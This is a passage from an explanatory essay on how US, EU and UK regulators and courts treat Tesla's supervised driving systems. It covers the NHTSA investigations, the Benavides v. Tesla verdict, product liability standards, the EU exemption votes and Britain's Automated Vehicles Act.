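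The investigation of poor visibility reached the engineering stage on March 18, 2026 and covers about 3.2 million cars. FSD relies entirely on cameras, so Tesla gave it software to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency is examining six more. Tesla said that a later update might have affected three of the nine. It also described limits in its data that NHTSA believes could have led it to report too few crashes.

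Nine crashes would hardly change FSD's overall record. At its latest rate of one major collision per 6.0 million miles, FSD would have had about 2,800 in the 16.7 billion miles that customers have driven with it. Even if all nine crashes were major, they would be about a third of 1% of that total. Someone who judged only the crash rate of driver and FSD together would have little reason to look at them. For NHTSA, the alleged defect is that FSD fails to alert the driver when it most needs supervision, and this could be an unreasonable risk however well FSD performs on clear days.

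NHTSA's questions to Tesla covered more than cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, the agency asked why Tesla had changed a visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It asked for a list of every form of misuse Tesla had considered, and of everything a driver may acceptably do while FSD is on. It also quoted 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Musk recommended a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and talks about taking a nap. Tesla's answers were due on August 12.

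The investigation of red lights and wrong-way driving began in October 2025 and is at the earlier stage. Ott reported that the number of complaints had grown from 58 to 62 by December, and NHTSA later gave Tesla until February 23, 2026 to answer its questions. The evaluation was still open in the summer. Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the error was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection.

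NHTSA states in the notice opening its investigation of FSD that the driver remains "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic law. The agency can still investigate the system because the driver's duty to stop at a red light doesn't cancel the maker's duty to sell a car without dangerous defects. If the agency finds that FSD starts moving too suddenly for anyone to intervene, it can treat that behaviour as a defect without counting the crashes that FSD prevents elsewhere.

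Driver monitoring may also come under more scrutiny. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's monitoring works.

### What the maker could have done instead

A recall fixes cars but doesn't compensate people who were injured, who normally have to sue. Robertson explains that American product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's specifications, such as a badly tightened bolt. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions. A design defect affects every car of the model, and is the most natural basis for a claim against a supervised driving system.

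Many states judge designs by whether there was a *reasonable alternative design*. The injured person has to show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by designing the product differently at reasonable cost, and that without the change the product was not reasonably safe. Courts in these states therefore compare the system on sale with the one the maker could have sold, so a system can be defective even if it is safer than driving by hand.

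Rival carmakers had already built plausible alternatives to the old Autopilot. A claim about sudden starts at red lights is harder to prove, because nobody can simply find the faulty line in a neural network and rewrite it. A lawyer might instead point to Tesla's own 2020 traffic-light feature, which at first required the driver to confirm before the car went through a green light. Tesla could reply that confirmations annoy drivers and might cause rear-end crashes. The jury would then have to weigh the whole alternative, including any harm it would add.

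British workplace safety law, which doesn't govern the approval of cars, has a stricter standard. Employers must reduce risks to employees and the public *as low as reasonably practicable*. In the classic case, from 1949, a miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to prove this, whereas an American plaintiff has to prove that the alternative was reasonable.

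The driver monitoring in the earlier example prevents crashes costing about $2,000 over a car's life. If it costs $3,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, and an American jury might well accept the maker's decision to leave it out. Under the British standard, the maker would probably have to install it, because $3,000 isn't grossly more than $2,000, but could refuse if it cost $30,000.

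Some risks are too high to accept, however much it would cost to reduce them. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, suggests that a risk of death of one in 10,000 a year is about the most that society should impose on a member of the public. Americans' average risk of dying on the road is slightly higher, at about 12 in 100,000 a year. The comparison is loose, because people partly choose to drive, but it shows that a system a little safer than human drivers may still pose an intolerable risk.

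### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

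McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla hadn't warned drivers adequately. Tesla had designed the steering function for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it on roads like this one, and its monitoring hadn't kept McGee's eyes on the road. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he had accepted responsibility for watching the road.

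On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company therefore owed about $243 million and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

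A year before the verdict, Robertson argued that makers were probably wrong to think that a duty to supervise leaves the driver with all the liability. Her reason is that a driver is usually liable for negligence, whereas a maker is liable for selling a defective product that causes harm. Proving that the driver was careless therefore doesn't disprove the defect. It can reduce the maker's share of the liability, as it did for Tesla, but states differ on whether to allow this. Robertson notes that Ohio's supreme court rejected such reductions in strict product liability in 1987, while Vermont's has held that they can be fair.

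She also describes a "double bind" for drivers, in which makers encourage them to trust the system, then cite the instruction to supervise when that trust leads to a crash. In 2016 Tesla released a video whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". A buyer who believed that would naturally read the warnings as something lawyers had insisted on.

Marketing matters particularly in Florida. The state's supreme court declined in 2015 to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design, and a jury there may decide whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under this test, a product has to be safer if its maker promises more. A driver using Autopilot could be safer than one driving by hand, and the system could still be less safe than its name led people to expect.

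So the jury didn't have to find that Autopilot made the roads more dangerous. It could have believed every figure Tesla has published and still reached the same verdict. It also didn't have to treat McGee's foot on the accelerator as decisive, because Tesla's design was one reason he felt able to look for a phone at that speed, and the car kept steering while he did.

One verdict shouldn't carry too much weight. California juries found for Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023, and the company settled with Walter Huang's family in 2024, just before a trial over the Mountain View crash. Leaving this to juries is also a problem in general, because they hear from people a system injured but never from people it saved. A series of large awards could discourage makers from offering a system that does more good than harm. But an award doesn't take a system off the road. Spread over the two million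 cars in the Autopilot recall, a $243 million award comes to about $120 per car, which a maker could afford if the system were worth having.

Drivers will probably keep facing most of the claims. Robertson reports that 5,000 to 12,000 American lawsuits accusing drivers of negligence have ended each year since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 product liability suits against carmakers.

### Approval before sale in Europe

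In the European Union, a maker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a supervised driving system. The main rule is UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. The driver remains responsible throughout. The maker must show that the system behaves acceptably within set limits, detects an inattentive driver and escalates its warnings. It must also report on how the system performs in use, and must not mislead customers when describing it. An authority can refuse a system that fails any of these requirements without calculating its crash rate.

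Some of what FSD does fell outside the regulation, so Tesla also needed an exemption. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* explains that Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technologies that don't comply with existing rules. The maker has to show that its technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then provisionally approve the technology for its own territory. Other countries may recognize that approval, and the authority can ask to have it extended to the whole EU.

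"At least as safe" can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, Tesla has to replace each safeguard it leaves out with an equally good one, so a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel needs a camera that keeps them at least as ready to act as holding it would. On a broad reading, Tesla could make up for a weaker safeguard with a better overall record. Tesla's collision figures mostly support its case under the broad reading. The narrow reading seems closer to the purpose of an exemption, because under the broad one a maker with a good enough record could ignore any rule it disliked.

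The Dutch authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't easily check how it weighed the evidence. Tesla has since published its own case for approval, but that doesn't show why RDW granted it.

The committee of member states has discussed the extension several times without voting. Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short of FSD Approval* that the committee postponed a vote from December 1 to December 15. By late November, 12 of the 27 countries had approved the system. Tesla needs 15 countries that together have 65% of the Union's population, and the population condition is much harder to meet. The 12 have about 129 million of roughly 450 million people, or 29%. Three more countries would be enough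 only if Germany were one of them, since even France, Spain and Poland would bring the total to only 63%. If the Commission refuses the extension, the Dutch authority must revoke its provisional approval six months later.

According to Prior, France and Sweden have withheld support because the system can exceed speed limits. Tesla agreed in September to a margin of up to 10%, but a Belgian campaign group recorded speeds up to 50% above the limit. Germany raised similar objections and called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla has since renamed the system in Europe. Regulators can make these objections about the machine's behaviour and the maker's choices without disputing Tesla's crash figures.

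### Britain's line between drivers and passengers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for how a car drives from the human to a company, but only while the car is driving itself and only if the government has authorised it as self-driving. An authorised car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road in order to intervene. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be convicted of offences such as running a red light. That person must still take over when the car properly requests it, and keeps other duties such as insuring the car.

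A supervised driving system can't qualify under the Act, however well the driver and system perform together, because it relies on someone watching. The driver keeps all the ordinary legal duties of driving. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself.

For cars that do qualify, Parliament chose a higher standard than the average human driver. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Careful and competent drivers don't set off at red lights, so a machine that sometimes did would be hard to reconcile with the first aim, even if it clearly achieved the second.

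The sharp line between supervised and self-driving systems gives a maker a reason to delay seeking authorisation, even once its system is good enough to drive alone. If the maker seeks authorisation, it takes on responsibility for every offence that occurs while the car is driving itself. If it keeps calling the system supervised, most of that responsibility stays with customers, who by then have very little reason to keep watching. Product liability claims reduce the advantage of waiting, but only when someone is hurt and can afford to sue.
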